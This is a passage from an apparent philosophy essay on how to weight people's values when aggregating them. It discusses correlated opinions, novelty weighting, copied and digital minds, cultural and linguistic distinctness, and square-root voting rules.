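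A million people who each converted after careful thought don't provide a million independent checks if they all considered the same three arguments. Barnett gives a similar example in which nobody copies anybody. Dawn tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, while millions of other people use the way they strut. Both methods are 90% reliable and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn judges a chicken to be female and everyone else judges it to be male, an outsider should consider the two answers equally likely. The millions of judgments together count only as much as Dawn's because they all rely on one method, even if each person discovered it separately.

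Splitting votes by ancestry would miss this kind of dependence, but comparing content might detect it. A million utilitarians who apply the same formula to a new case resemble the chicken-sexers, so their verdicts on that case count as one piece of evidence. Each person's decision to accept the formula could still be separate evidence for it.

### How many opinions a million people amount to

Most people are neither clones of a guru nor wholly independent. Suppose the right answer to some moral question is a number, such as the share of their income that rich people should give away. Each of n people gives an estimate. Their errors average out to zero in the long run, each error has variance σ² (the average squared error), and any two people's errors have correlation ρ. If ρ is 0, their errors are unrelated, and if ρ is 1, they all make the same error. The variance of the group's average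 estimate is

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

The average of m independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions,

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Why Are Experts Correlated?* credits this formula to Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. With a correlation of 0.5, ten people count as 1.8 independent opinions, and a million count as just under two. The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is ten for a correlation of 0.1 and a hundred for 0.01.

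This is very close to what novelty weighting was meant to achieve, and it has a justification. But the result depends almost entirely on ρ, and we would have to know the right answers to measure the correlation between people's moral errors. Using a single ρ for everyone is also a simplification. If the million people belonged to two equally large traditions that had never been in contact, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each, they would count as about four opinions instead of two.

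### What a novelty weight leaves out

Suppose one more person disagrees with the million, and this dissenter's errors are unrelated to theirs. The most accurate way to combine the estimates is to weight each by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The million together have a precision of 2/σ². If the dissenter is as reliable as each of them, the dissenter's precision is 1/σ², giving the dissenter one third of the total weight. If the dissenter's error variance is instead 100σ², the precision is 0.01/σ² and the share falls to 0.01/2.01, or about 0.5%.

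The dissenter could submit the same text in both cases. Its novelty would then be the same, because K(x | others) depends only on the texts, while reliability depends on how a text relates to the truth.

Even 0.5% is about 5,000 times the dissenter's share under headcount weighting. Two hundred equally unreliable dissenters would match the whole million if their errors were independent and cancelled out on average, which isn't true of cranks who all err in the same direction.

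Yes-or-no questions show more fully how novelty and evidence come apart. Suppose there are a thousand moral questions, and the right answers follow no pattern. A community has one agreed list of answers, of which 90% are right. Someone new joins and differs from the community on a proportion d of the questions, scattered at random. Their novelty is then about

1,000 × [−d log₂ d − (1 − d) log₂(1 − d)] bits.

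The last column of the table shows what each of their answers adds for someone who already knows the community's list.

| The new person | Differs from the community on | Novelty | Effect of each answer on the odds that it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the community | 0% | 0 bits | None |
| Copies, but gives the opposite answer whenever a die shows six | 17% | 650 bits | None |
| Judges independently and is right 90% of the time | 18% | 680 bits | Multiplies them by 9 |
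| Judges independently and is right 10% of the time | 82% | 680 bits | Divides them by 9 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 1,000 bits | None |

The example of the person with the die comes from Barnett, who calls this noisy copying. Such a person is right more often than not, and nobody can fully predict their answers, but they add only a record of die rolls to the community's list. The best and worst judges in the table have the same novelty, and the noisy copier's novelty is almost the same as theirs.

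Greater reliability can reduce novelty. If the community and the independent judge were each right 99% of the time, they would differ on only 2% of the questions. The judge's novelty would fall from 680 bits to 140, even though each answer would now multiply the odds by 99. Barnett notes that two people who are each right five times out of six must agree at least two thirds of the time, however separately they work. His definition of independence allows for this agreement. Two people's opinions are independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning one opinion wouldn't change the probability of the other. A compressor can't apply this test because the texts don't show which claims are true.

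### Who could measure moral reliability?

In many fields, we can judge how reliable people are from their past record, which Goldman thinks may be a layperson's best evidence. Most people today can't tell whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can check an astronomer's prediction. Moral claims can't be checked this way. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes Sarah McGrath's remark that "we possess no . . . independent check for moral expertise". Even later agreement with the early opponents of slavery isn't a fully independent check, because the people who now judge them right hold views that descend partly from theirs.

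We can still look for indirect signs. Value systems include factual beliefs, some of which we can test. We can also look for self-interest, as when a slaveholder defends slavery. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He also suggests watching which side in a debate can answer the other's objections. These signs are weak, and none of them involves description length.

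Without better evidence, one could assume that everyone is equally reliable, which gives the lone dissenter a third of the weight. That is a lot of weight to assign on an assumption nobody can check, and a dissenter with poor judgment would get as much of it as a wise one.

### Mill on hearing dissenters

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defended unusual opinions without first asking whether the people who hold them are reliable. He argued that an unpopular opinion may be true, and that even a mistaken one often contains part of the truth that the prevailing opinion leaves out. He also held that, since nobody is infallible, the rest of mankind has no right to silence even one dissenter.

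A truth that almost everyone has missed can only be in content that almost nobody shares, but this doesn't justify novelty weighting, because most such content isn't a missed truth. Suppose one unusual opinion in a thousand is right. People who hear all thousand and consider the arguments can reject the other 999, so they lose some time and may gain a truth. A procedure that gives extra weight to all thousand strengthens the 999 errors too.

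Mill distinguished between giving people a hearing and giving them extra votes. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he wanted minorities to have seats in parliament in proportion to their numbers, so that others would have to listen to them. But he proposed extra votes for competence, not for being unusual. He took more education and more demanding occupations as signs of competence, though one can object to these signs.

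Novelty weighting also penalizes dissenters when their arguments spread, as Mill hoped good arguments would. Under leave-one-out, a society's only opponent of slavery loses the weight for that conviction after persuading a single neighbour.

Still, dissenters can persuade people only if somebody listens, and a procedure that adds up everyone's present values includes no discussion. An opinion can then matter only through its weight, so Mill's argument has some force there. It has less force against coherent extrapolated volition, which is based on what people would want if they knew more. Knowing more presumably includes hearing the dissenter's best arguments, so good arguments would move other people's extrapolated wishes towards the dissenter's view without any extra weight. Lackey similarly recommends treating experts as advisers whose testimony we weigh with our other evidence, rather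 than as authorities whose word replaces our own reasons.

### When separate traditions agree

A truth that several traditions discovered separately has no novelty. Confucius taught people not to do to others what they would not want done to themselves. Five centuries later the rabbi Hillel taught much the same, and he is very unlikely to have heard of Confucius. Suppose several independent traditions each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question like this, and that we thought yes and no equally likely before consulting them. An answer is then 70% likely to be right if one tradition gives it, 84% likely if two agree on it, and 99% likely if five do.

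If value systems are evidence, independent agreement should raise the weight of the shared conclusion. But the Shapley rule only divides credit for the conclusion among the traditions that reached it, and leave-one-out gives them none. Agreeing on one question would also reduce the traditions' influence on every other question. Precision weighting avoids this loss of influence because a tradition's precision depends on how its members reached their views, and so doesn't change when we discover that another tradition agrees.

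How strongly agreement supports a claim depends on what produced the agreement. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, examines Finnur Dellsén's proof that agreement is better evidence when the experts are more independent. The proof assumes that independent and dependent groups are equally likely to agree on a true claim. Since dependent groups agree more often overall, all their additional agreement must then be on false claims. If we instead assume that both kinds of group are equally likely to agree on a false claim, the result is reversed. Probability theory alone therefore can't show that independence is valuable. We also need a reason to think that influence spreads errors more than truths.

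Wright's own case for independence is that people with varied skills and viewpoints catch more errors. Ten identical experts who work separately are more like one person checking the same evidence ten times. But two experts who explain their reasoning to each other may rule out possibilities that neither could exclude alone, which would make their opinions both more dependent and more reliable. So traditions that have argued with one another for centuries shouldn't automatically count for less than isolated ones.

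Data from other fields also give reason for caution. Cooke (2025) found in *Wisdom or Madness* that agreement among experts didn't predict how well a panel forecast quantities whose true values later became known. But members of such panels often have similar training, and separate moral traditions may be more independent of one another.

All human traditions share human nature. If evolution made people favour their relatives, every tradition would tend to approve of doing so whether or not it was right, so the correlation between traditions probably never falls to zero. Agreement on a principle is better evidence when the principle goes against a common bias, as a duty to help strangers does.

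Compression might help to estimate how dependent two traditions are. A teacher who finds the same odd mistake in two exam papers suspects copying, but matching correct answers are little evidence of it. Since we don't have a list of moral mistakes, we could compare arbitrary details. If two traditions share the wording of a prayer or the date of a feast, they probably have a common source, and their agreement on moral questions should count for less. Overlap in such details would be a rough guide to ρ, but we would have to estimate reliability some other way.

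### If there are no moral facts

The argument assumes that value systems can be right or wrong. If moral questions have no right answers, nobody's answer contains an error, so σ² and ρ have no meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise limits its discussion to disagreements about facts, which it separates from disagreements about taste.

Goldman discusses a similar possibility in science. On one reading, some sociologists hold that scientists' beliefs come entirely from negotiation with other scientists and never reflect nature. If that were true, scientists would be no more likely to agree on a hypothesis when it was true than when it was false, and their agreement would never be evidence for it. The same would hold in ethics if there were no moral facts. We would then lose this reason for discounting the guru's followers and for giving an independent dissenter a third of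 the weight.

Value systems might instead be evidence of something else, such as what people would want after reflection. Coherent extrapolated volition has a target of this kind, which exists whether or not there are moral facts. Duplicates would then not be redundant in the way that repeated readings from one thermometer are. They would be more like people of equal weight in a crowd whose total weight we want to know, since each person adds to the total. If the right outcome depends on what each person would want, every follower of the guru is part of what the procedure is meant to measure. A follower who only repeats the guru's words may want something else after reflection, which is a reason to find out more about that person's wishes, not to count them less.

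Value systems usually mix beliefs about what is right with what people want for themselves. If an advertisement makes a million people want a park, and they would all enjoy it, then a million people benefit from building it. If one book convinces a million people that a certain punishment is just, their agreement is hardly better evidence than the book. A procedure could discount copies of beliefs about what is right and count every person's wants for themselves equally, but it would have to classify each statement as one or the other. People whose agreement is weak evidence about justice may also still be entitled to an equal say in it.

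## Distinctness, the claims of persons and the worth of cultures

Values may be evidence about what is right, but people usually treat their own as something more. A farmer who opposes a dam isn't just giving the planners information. She is making a claim on them, and she expects it to count as much as anyone else's, even if a thousand neighbours have already said the same thing. (Where the worked examples below name no source, they are illustrations.)

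### Equal standing and the cost of agreeing

The usual argument for headcount weighting starts from claims like the farmer's. Mill credited Jeremy Bentham with the rule "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one." In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives a version for people who disagree about justice, arguing that majority voting respects them because it gives each person's view the greatest weight compatible with equal weight for everyone else's. If the planners gave the farmer's objection almost no weight because a thousand people had already made it, they would in effect be telling her that she had lost her say because her neighbours spoke first.

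Novelty weighting treats people alike in the sense that it ignores names, so two people who swapped value systems would also swap weights. But Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority voting is the only rule for choosing between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds positively to support. Novelty weighting can violate the last condition, which requires that gaining a supporter never hurts an option and is enough to break a tie.

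Suppose Anna opposes the dam because of a river religion that takes 30 bits to describe. Ben and Carla support it for reasons that take 20 and 5 bits. Their reasons don't overlap, so Anna outweighs the other two by 30 bits to 25 and the dam is not built. Then Carla gives up her view and adopts Anna's religion. Under leave-one-out, Anna and Carla now have no weight, because their reasons are the same, and only Ben's 20 bits count. Carla's switch to opposing the dam therefore causes it to be built, even though two of the three people now oppose it.

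The Shapley rule would give Anna and Carla 15 bits each, so together they would outweigh Ben. But if Ben's reasons took 40 bits, Anna's side would lose however many people joined it, because the same 30 bits would be divided among more people. A large common core would reduce this effect, because the Shapley rule divides the core by headcount. In either case, people who talk to their neighbours and come to agree with them lose influence, while those who refuse to listen keep theirs. Anyone who understood the rule would have a reason to exaggerate how much they differ from others.

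A known fault of headcount is that the same minority can lose every time. The legal scholar Lani Guinier opens *The Tyranny of the Majority* (1994) with a puzzle from a children's magazine, in which four children want to play tag and two want to play hide-and-seek. Her young son answered that they would play both, one after the other. Taking turns helps the two children because they would otherwise always lose. That reason would hold whether the rules of hide-and-seek were long or short, and even if the game were just tag with a small change.

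In the thread on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, the commenter Dre pointed out that giving each person one vote needs a justification beyond the number of people there are. Equal standing justifies it, as long as we can tell how many people there are.

### Does a copied mind have a separate claim?

One commenter in the thread expected future minds to fork and merge as routinely as computer processes do, and thought this doomed any ethical theory based on counting people. Another described a scientist who splits himself into trillions of branches to test trillions of hypotheses, then merges them when one finds the answer. If the AI took its census while he was split, he would have trillions of votes without having tried to cheat.

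In *Quantity of Experience* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences (Duplication) or share one (Unification). He defends Duplication mainly with a moral argument. If Unification is true, copying a brain that is in severe pain adds no pain, so there is no objection to making the copy on that ground. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing someone could become less wrong because an exact copy of the resulting brain state exists elsewhere. And if the universe is infinite, as he thinks likely, every possible human brain state almost certainly exists somewhere already, so under Unification nobody could cause any pain.

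Even so, the number of experiences may not be a whole number. Bostrom imagines a computer that runs a conscious mind. Someone divides each of its wires and components lengthwise with a thin insulator, then moves the two halves apart. There is one stream of experience at the start and two at the end. He argues that the second stream begins when the insulator goes in, because the halves can then compute independently. If the insulator covers only part of the circuitry, only part of the experience may be duplicated.

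Bostrom sets aside whether there would be one person or two, so his argument about duplication bears on how much pain there is but not on how many votes to allocate.

The physicist Adrian Kent considers good lives instead of pain and reaches a different result. In *Replication Ethics*, he imagines that Alice and many others are 21 and terminally ill, and that computers could emulate the rest of their lives from brain scans. All the lives would be equally good, and none would affect anything outside its own computer. We can either run Alice's life N times or run N different people's lives once each. Kent calls the view that repeating Alice's life adds nothing "replication futility", and the weaker view that N Alices are worth less than N different people "replication inferiority". He finds it hard to escape the intuition that creating a universe with a billion identical Alices is less good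 than creating one with a billion different individuals.

If one of Alice's otherwise identical lives contains a brief glitch in which a single pixel of her vision changes shade, it can hardly be worth a whole extra life. Anyone who discounts exact copies therefore has to discount near-copies too, which requires a measure of the distance between lives. Kent suggests that we could, perhaps wisely, treat any two people alive today as infinitely far apart, so that the measure doesn't discount them. But if the possible lives form a compact space (a kind of bounded space), a large enough population must contain two lives that are as close as we like.

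Bostrom and Kent seem to conflict, but they consider different cases. Kent asks which lives to create, before any of the emulations exists. Suppose instead that the billion Alices are already running, and a fault is about to give each of them an hour of agony. Under Unification, an engineer who repaired all the computers but one would prevent no pain, because all the Alices share one experience and the last would still have it. That is very hard to believe. One can prefer variety when deciding whom to create and still think that each existing Alice has a full claim to relief.

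### Limiting a copy's vote without discounting its welfare

Even if copies have full claims to welfare, it doesn't follow that they should have full votes. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, accept the principle that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status however they came into existence. But they imagine that ordinary humans could duplicate themselves at will, and expect constitutions would then change so that elections weren't decided by who could afford the most "voting-clones". One change they mention is the vote-splitting rule. If we would accept such a change for ourselves, they argue, a similar one may be acceptable for digital minds.

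Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, add that equal moral status doesn't require equal treatment in every respect. For example, the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to remove the incentive to make them. They think that once people can manufacture minds that reliably support a cause, we must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the manufacturing. Hospitals already separate welfare from votes when they treat children and foreign visitors, who can't vote, as carefully as they treat voters.

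This separation is harder to make in Harsanyi's sum, where wᵢ also multiplies a person's wish not to be in pain. If a trillion copies share one vote, each copy's agony counts for a trillionth of anyone else's. To avoid that, the procedure would need a sum like

U(x) = Σ Pᵢ(x) + Σ wᵢEᵢ(x),

where Pᵢ(x) is how good outcome x is for person i's own life and Eᵢ(x) is how well it fits what i wants for everyone else. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a similar line in the 1970s between personal and external preferences. Copies would have a small wᵢ and a full Pᵢ. But the line is hard to draw for someone whose own happiness depends on how others live, and Dr. Evil could give his copies minds that suffer whenever he isn't in charge.

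Even a perfect separation wouldn't protect everyone else, because a trillion beings with full claims to welfare can exhaust a budget even if none of them can vote. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a universal basic income. If copies qualify and multiply quickly, an equal payment has to fall below what a human needs to survive. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the paper conflates a large number of ordinary claims with a single being's extraordinarily strong one. The distinction is fair, and copies have ordinary claims, but either kind can exhaust the budget. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. They think humans could still do extremely well because they expect digital minds to produce so much wealth.

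Another risk is that nobody would protect beings who have no vote. Mill warned in *Considerations on Representative Government* that the interests of a group without representatives are always in danger of being overlooked. A trillion copies with one vote between them would depend heavily on other people's goodwill.

So the reply works best alongside limits on making copies. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* objects that such proposals adapt the language of human rights to beings it may not fit, and some of the difficulties above support that objection. But none of this is a reason to discount two neighbours who independently come to oppose a dam.

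### Are cultures valuable because they differ?

If what individuals are owed can't justify novelty weighting, perhaps the value of what they share can. If the last forty people who hold a rare creed died, many would say that the world had lost the creed as well as forty lives.

UNESCO's Universal Declaration on Cultural Diversity, which its member states adopted in 2001, says that cultural diversity, as a source of exchange, innovation and creativity, is "as necessary for humankind as biodiversity is for nature", and calls it the common heritage of humanity. It also says that nobody may invoke cultural diversity to infringe human rights.

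The philosopher Charles Taylor argues in *The Politics of Recognition* (1992) that people form their identities partly through how others see them, so a society that treats their culture as worthless can do them real harm. He proposes presuming that everyone can learn something important from any culture that has animated a whole society for a considerable time. Careful study could then confirm or overturn this presumption. Taylor thinks declaring a culture valuable on principle, without studying it, would be condescending. Relying on a compressor would be roughly the same, since it can rate a culture as distinctive without anyone having to understand it.

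Will Kymlicka, in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), defends minority rights on the grounds of individual freedom. To choose how to live, people need options that make sense to them, and they get these from the language, history and institutions of their society. Members of a minority nation can therefore justly claim protection for their culture when the majority's decisions might otherwise overwhelm it. Kymlicka supports protecting a group from outside pressure but generally opposes letting it restrict its own members. He thinks the argument that minority cultures enrich everyone by adding variety is too weak to support minority rights by itself, partly because the benefits to the majority may be small compared with the burdens.

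Brian Barry objected to much of this in *Culture and Equality* (2001). He held that a culture isn't the kind of thing that can have rights. A group that shares a language may have valid claims, but these come from the interests of its members. He also argued that cultures include beliefs about what is true and right, and since those beliefs contradict each other, we can't coherently affirm all cultures as equally good.

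Waldron objects in *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992) that people need cultural materials but don't need them all to come from one culture. He describes someone of Irish descent in San Francisco who eats Chinese food, listens to Italian opera on Japanese equipment and practises Buddhist meditation. He adds that real cultures constantly change and borrow, so a policy of preservation often protects a favoured version of a culture from one moment in its history. Novelty weighting would give little weight to the values of Waldron's cosmopolitan. If someone picks a view on each of ten subjects from twenty well-known traditions, the only new information is which tradition supplied each view. Recording those choices takes 10 × log₂ 20 ≈ 43 bits, however carefully the person made them.

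None of these writers bases a culture's value on uniqueness itself. If two peoples on distant islands met for the first time and found that they had developed identical cultures, Taylor would still think each culture deserved a respectful hearing, and Kymlicka would still think each gave its members a context for their choices. Barry would still look to the interests of the islanders. Only the argument from diversity implies that there is less to preserve than we thought, and even in that argument, difference is a means to creativity and exchange. Under leave-one-out, by contrast, both cultures would lose all their weight once they met.

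### Ranking species and languages by distinctness

UNESCO's comparison with biodiversity is useful because biologists have tried to measure biodiversity. Conservation programmes can't save every species, so the EDGE programme uses the score from Isaac and colleagues to give priority to threatened species with few close relatives.

Biologists value distinct species for several reasons. Cardillo (2023), in *Phylogenetic diversity in conservation*, separates intrinsic value, which a species would have even if nobody valued it, from existence value, which comes from people being glad that it exists. The main argument for measuring evolutionary history, though, is practical. Species that diverged long ago should differ in many features, including some we haven't discovered and may one day need. The possible future usefulness of these features is called option value.

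Mazel, Pennell and colleagues (2018), in *Prioritizing phylogenetic diversity captures functional diversity unreliably*, tested part of this argument on more than 15,000 species of mammals, birds and tropical fish. They chose sets of species that covered as much evolutionary history as possible, and measured how wide a range of ecological traits, such as diet and body mass, each set contained. They compared the result with random sets of the same size and with the best possible sets, using the score

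(history-based set − random set) / (best set − random set).

A score of 0 means that choosing by evolutionary history captured no more trait diversity than choosing at random, and 100% means that it captured as much as possible. The average score was 18%. Averages for particular regions and families ranged from −85% to 92%, and 88% of them were positive. But individual sets varied a good deal, and in 36% of trials a random choice captured more trait diversity than one based on evolutionary history.

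Some of the failures are easy to explain. In the Sahara, the cheetah lives alongside a small, closely related desert cat. A method based on evolutionary history tends to keep only one of them, and when it drops the cheetah, it loses a large predator unlike anything else in the area. In New Guinea, the method keeps many bats whose ancestors separated long ago but which still have similar traits. A measure of distinctness can therefore miss an important recent difference and give weight to an old one that hardly matters.

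Owen, Gumbs and colleagues (2019), several of whom worked for the EDGE programme, objected in *Global conservation of phylogenetic diversity captures more than just functional diversity* that a few ecological traits are much narrower than the features they want to save. Their examples were a spider venom that may protect the brain after a stroke and a substance in Tasmanian devil milk that fights resistant bacteria. Mazel, Pennell and colleagues (2019) agreed that theirs was only one of many possible tests and said they had never called for abandoning the method, but they wanted data rather than anecdotes. Cardillo argues that if the target includes every unknown feature, no study can show that the method fails to capture it. He finds the later evidence mixed. One favourable result comes from South Africa's Cape region, where evolutionary history was a better predictor of where useful plants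 grow than the number of plant types.

The rankings can also be fragile. According to Wicke and Mooers, removing certain species from a family tree can completely reverse the distinctiveness ranking of those that remain. If the same were true of value systems, losing one could make the least distinctive of the others the most distinctive.

The closest thing to an EDGE list for cultures is a ranking of languages. In *Tongues on the EDGE*, Perrault, Farrell and Davies (2017) ranked 350 Austronesian languages using a family tree based on 210 basic words. They measured the tree's branches by how many words had changed rather than by time, because languages change at different rates. Norwegian's basic vocabulary, for instance, has changed five times as fast as Icelandic's since the two languages separated. Kavalan, a language of Taiwan with 24 speakers in 2000, came first with 3.36 times the average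 distinctness, and Indonesian came last with 0.15 times.

This is a sensible way to decide which language to record first, but it would be absurd to distribute votes by it. Indonesian has roughly 200 million speakers, so if each language were given a weight equal to its distinctness, a Kavalan speaker would count for almost 200 million times as much as an Indonesian speaker. Perrault and colleagues also calculate that losing one average indigenous language of Taiwan would reduce the family's distinctness more than losing all four of French Polynesia's endangered languages. Yet a Polynesian grandmother who wants her grandchildren to understand her has as much at stake as a Taiwanese one, even though the Polynesian's language has closer relatives.

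Bromham (2023), in *Language endangerment*, notes that biologists don't have to consider how an endangered species feels, but linguists have to respect what a language means to its speakers. Languages also borrow from each other, which a simple family tree doesn't show. Perrault and colleagues warn that they may have overrated Magori, a language of Papua New Guinea, because it borrowed heavily from a neighbour outside the family. Coronado, Riera and Rosselló (2018), in *The Fair Proportion is a Shapley Value on phylogenetic networks too*, prove that the Shapley rule can still divide credit when branches merge as well as split. Their result would help with the arithmetic for mixed cultures, but someone would still have to decide whether the features in the tree are the ones that matter.

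### A few bits apart and completely opposed

Ethics offers a more extreme version of the cheetah and desert cat example. Suppose one person thinks that suffering is bad and has worked out in detail what follows for medicine, war and farming. A second person holds the same theory with "bad" changed to "good". As with the dissenter who reversed all of society's answers, describing the second person's values takes only a few bits more than describing the first's, yet the second person's best outcome is the first person's worst. A commenter in the Dr. Evil thread noted that every possible human mind has a counterpart with the sign of its utility function flipped.

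Suppose two religious communities each have a calendar that assigns one of 64 observances to each day of the year. Each calendar takes 365 × 6 = 2,190 bits. If the communities developed their calendars independently, neither calendar helps to predict the other, and each has a novelty of about 2,190 bits. But the communities can live side by side, and need a joint decision only when both want the same hall on the same day.

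In a population where most people have a private calendar, the person who likes suffering would therefore have hardly any weight. The only humane member of a cruel society would have just as little, so this result is less good than it looks.

One could try to repair this by weighting people according to how much they disagree about outcomes. With each person's utilities scaled to run from 0 to 1, the disagreement between i and j is the average of |Uᵢ(x) − Uⱼ(x)| over a list of possible outcomes. Each person's weight is their average disagreement with everybody else. This measure would put two people who differ only in their calendars very close together and the two theories of suffering very far apart.

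This gives a better measure of conflict, but it produces terrible weights. Suppose 99 people have the utility function U and one sadist has the opposite, 1 − U. Let D be the disagreement between them. The sadist disagrees with everyone, so his weight is D. Each of the others disagrees with one person out of 99, so each has a weight of D/99. The weighted sum is

D × (1 − U) + 99 × (D/99) × U = D,

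which is the same for every outcome. One sadist has cancelled out 99 people, and he would cancel out a million just as easily. Under headcount weighting, the sum would be 98U + 1, and the outcome the 99 prefer would win.

The rule limits the influence people can gain by copying themselves, but not by much. Every disagreement between two people adds equally to both their weights. If Dr. Evil makes a trillion copies of himself, nearly all the disagreements are between a copy and someone who isn't a copy, so he and his copies get almost exactly half the total weight. Anyone who moves towards a compromise also loses weight, because they then disagree less with the people around them.

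The measure also depends on the list of outcomes. If 900 of the 1,000 outcomes differ only in the date of a feast, the calendars will matter again. Scaling everyone's utilities to the same range creates another problem. Shulman and Bostrom point out that methods that give "equal say" based on preferences alone may give a digital thermostat as much say as a complicated mind.

Disagreement over outcomes is more useful for deciding when we need weights. If both communities can keep their own calendars, nobody has to compare them. We need weights only for questions on which people can't all have their way, such as whether to allow torture.

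### Between one vote per group and one vote per person

A small culture has almost no influence on those shared questions if each person gets equal weight, but its members have far more than their share if each group does. Federations have faced this problem for centuries and have found several compromises that don't require measuring distinctness.

One is to give each group votes in proportion to the square root of its size. Lionel Penrose proposed this for international assemblies in *The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting* (1946). His reasoning assumes that each country holds an internal vote and its delegate then casts all its votes for the winning side. If n people in a country vote as if by tossing coins, the chance that one person's vote decides the result is about

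√(2/(πn)).

A voter's chance of deciding their country's vote is 1 in 125 with ten thousand voters and 1 in 1,250 with a million. Each voter in a country with a hundred times as many voters therefore has a tenth of the chance, and the country's delegate needs ten times as much power in the assembly to make up for this. Poland campaigned unsuccessfully for a square-root system in the European Union in 2007. Under that system, Germany would have had about twelve times as many votes as Malta, though it has about 150 times as many people.

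Penrose's rule aims to give persons equal influence and assigns no value to groups as such. It also assumes that people vote independently, as if by tossing coins. Real voters influence each other and respond to the same events, so large electorates produce ties much less often than the formula predicts. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, found that election data don't fit the formula. If a voter's chance of deciding a vote is instead proportional to 1/n, equal influence requires weights proportional to n, which means weighting groups by headcount.

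The argument for square-root weights doesn't apply to Harsanyi's sum, because there is no internal vote for one person to decide. If a group of n people enters the sum with the average of its members' utilities, each member controls 1/n of the group's weight, so giving everyone equal influence requires a weight of n. Someone who wants square-root weights for value systems has to defend them as a deliberate favour to small groups.

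Another option is to average the two extremes, dividing half the total weight equally among groups and half equally among people. The table compares these rules for three groups with a million, ten thousand and a hundred members. The last column shows the weight the largest group would have if it split into two equal groups that still wanted the same things.

| Rule | Million | Ten thousand | Hundred | Weight of a person in the smallest group, compared with one in the largest | Largest group after splitting |
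|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.01% | The same | 99.0% |
| Square root | 90.1% | 9.0% | 0.9% | 100 times | 92.8% |
| Half and half | 66.2% | 17.2% | 16.7% | 2,500 times | 74.5% |
| Equal per group | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 10,000 times | 50.0% |

The square-root rule is the mildest departure from headcount, and it resists simple copying fairly well. If eight billion people belong to a thousand groups of equal size, those groups have about 2.8 million votes in total. A trillion copies of Dr. Evil in one group would add a million votes, or 26% of the new total. But he could register the copies as a million sects with a million members each. Each sect would have a thousand votes, and together they would have 99.7% of the total.

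A third compromise requires two majorities. Swiss constitutional amendments need a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. The Council of the European Union usually needs 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the population. If Dr. Evil's copies counted as one canton, they could block any proposal in the popular vote, but they couldn't pass one without the support of other cantons. This suits a procedure that can safely do nothing when people disagree, as coherent extrapolated volition is meant to, but it would be disastrous for one that had to act.

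All these compromises need an agreed list of groups. Countries and cantons have borders, and a canton can't double its votes by declaring itself two cantons. But a church can split over the date of Easter, and somebody would have to decide whether the two halves were still one group.
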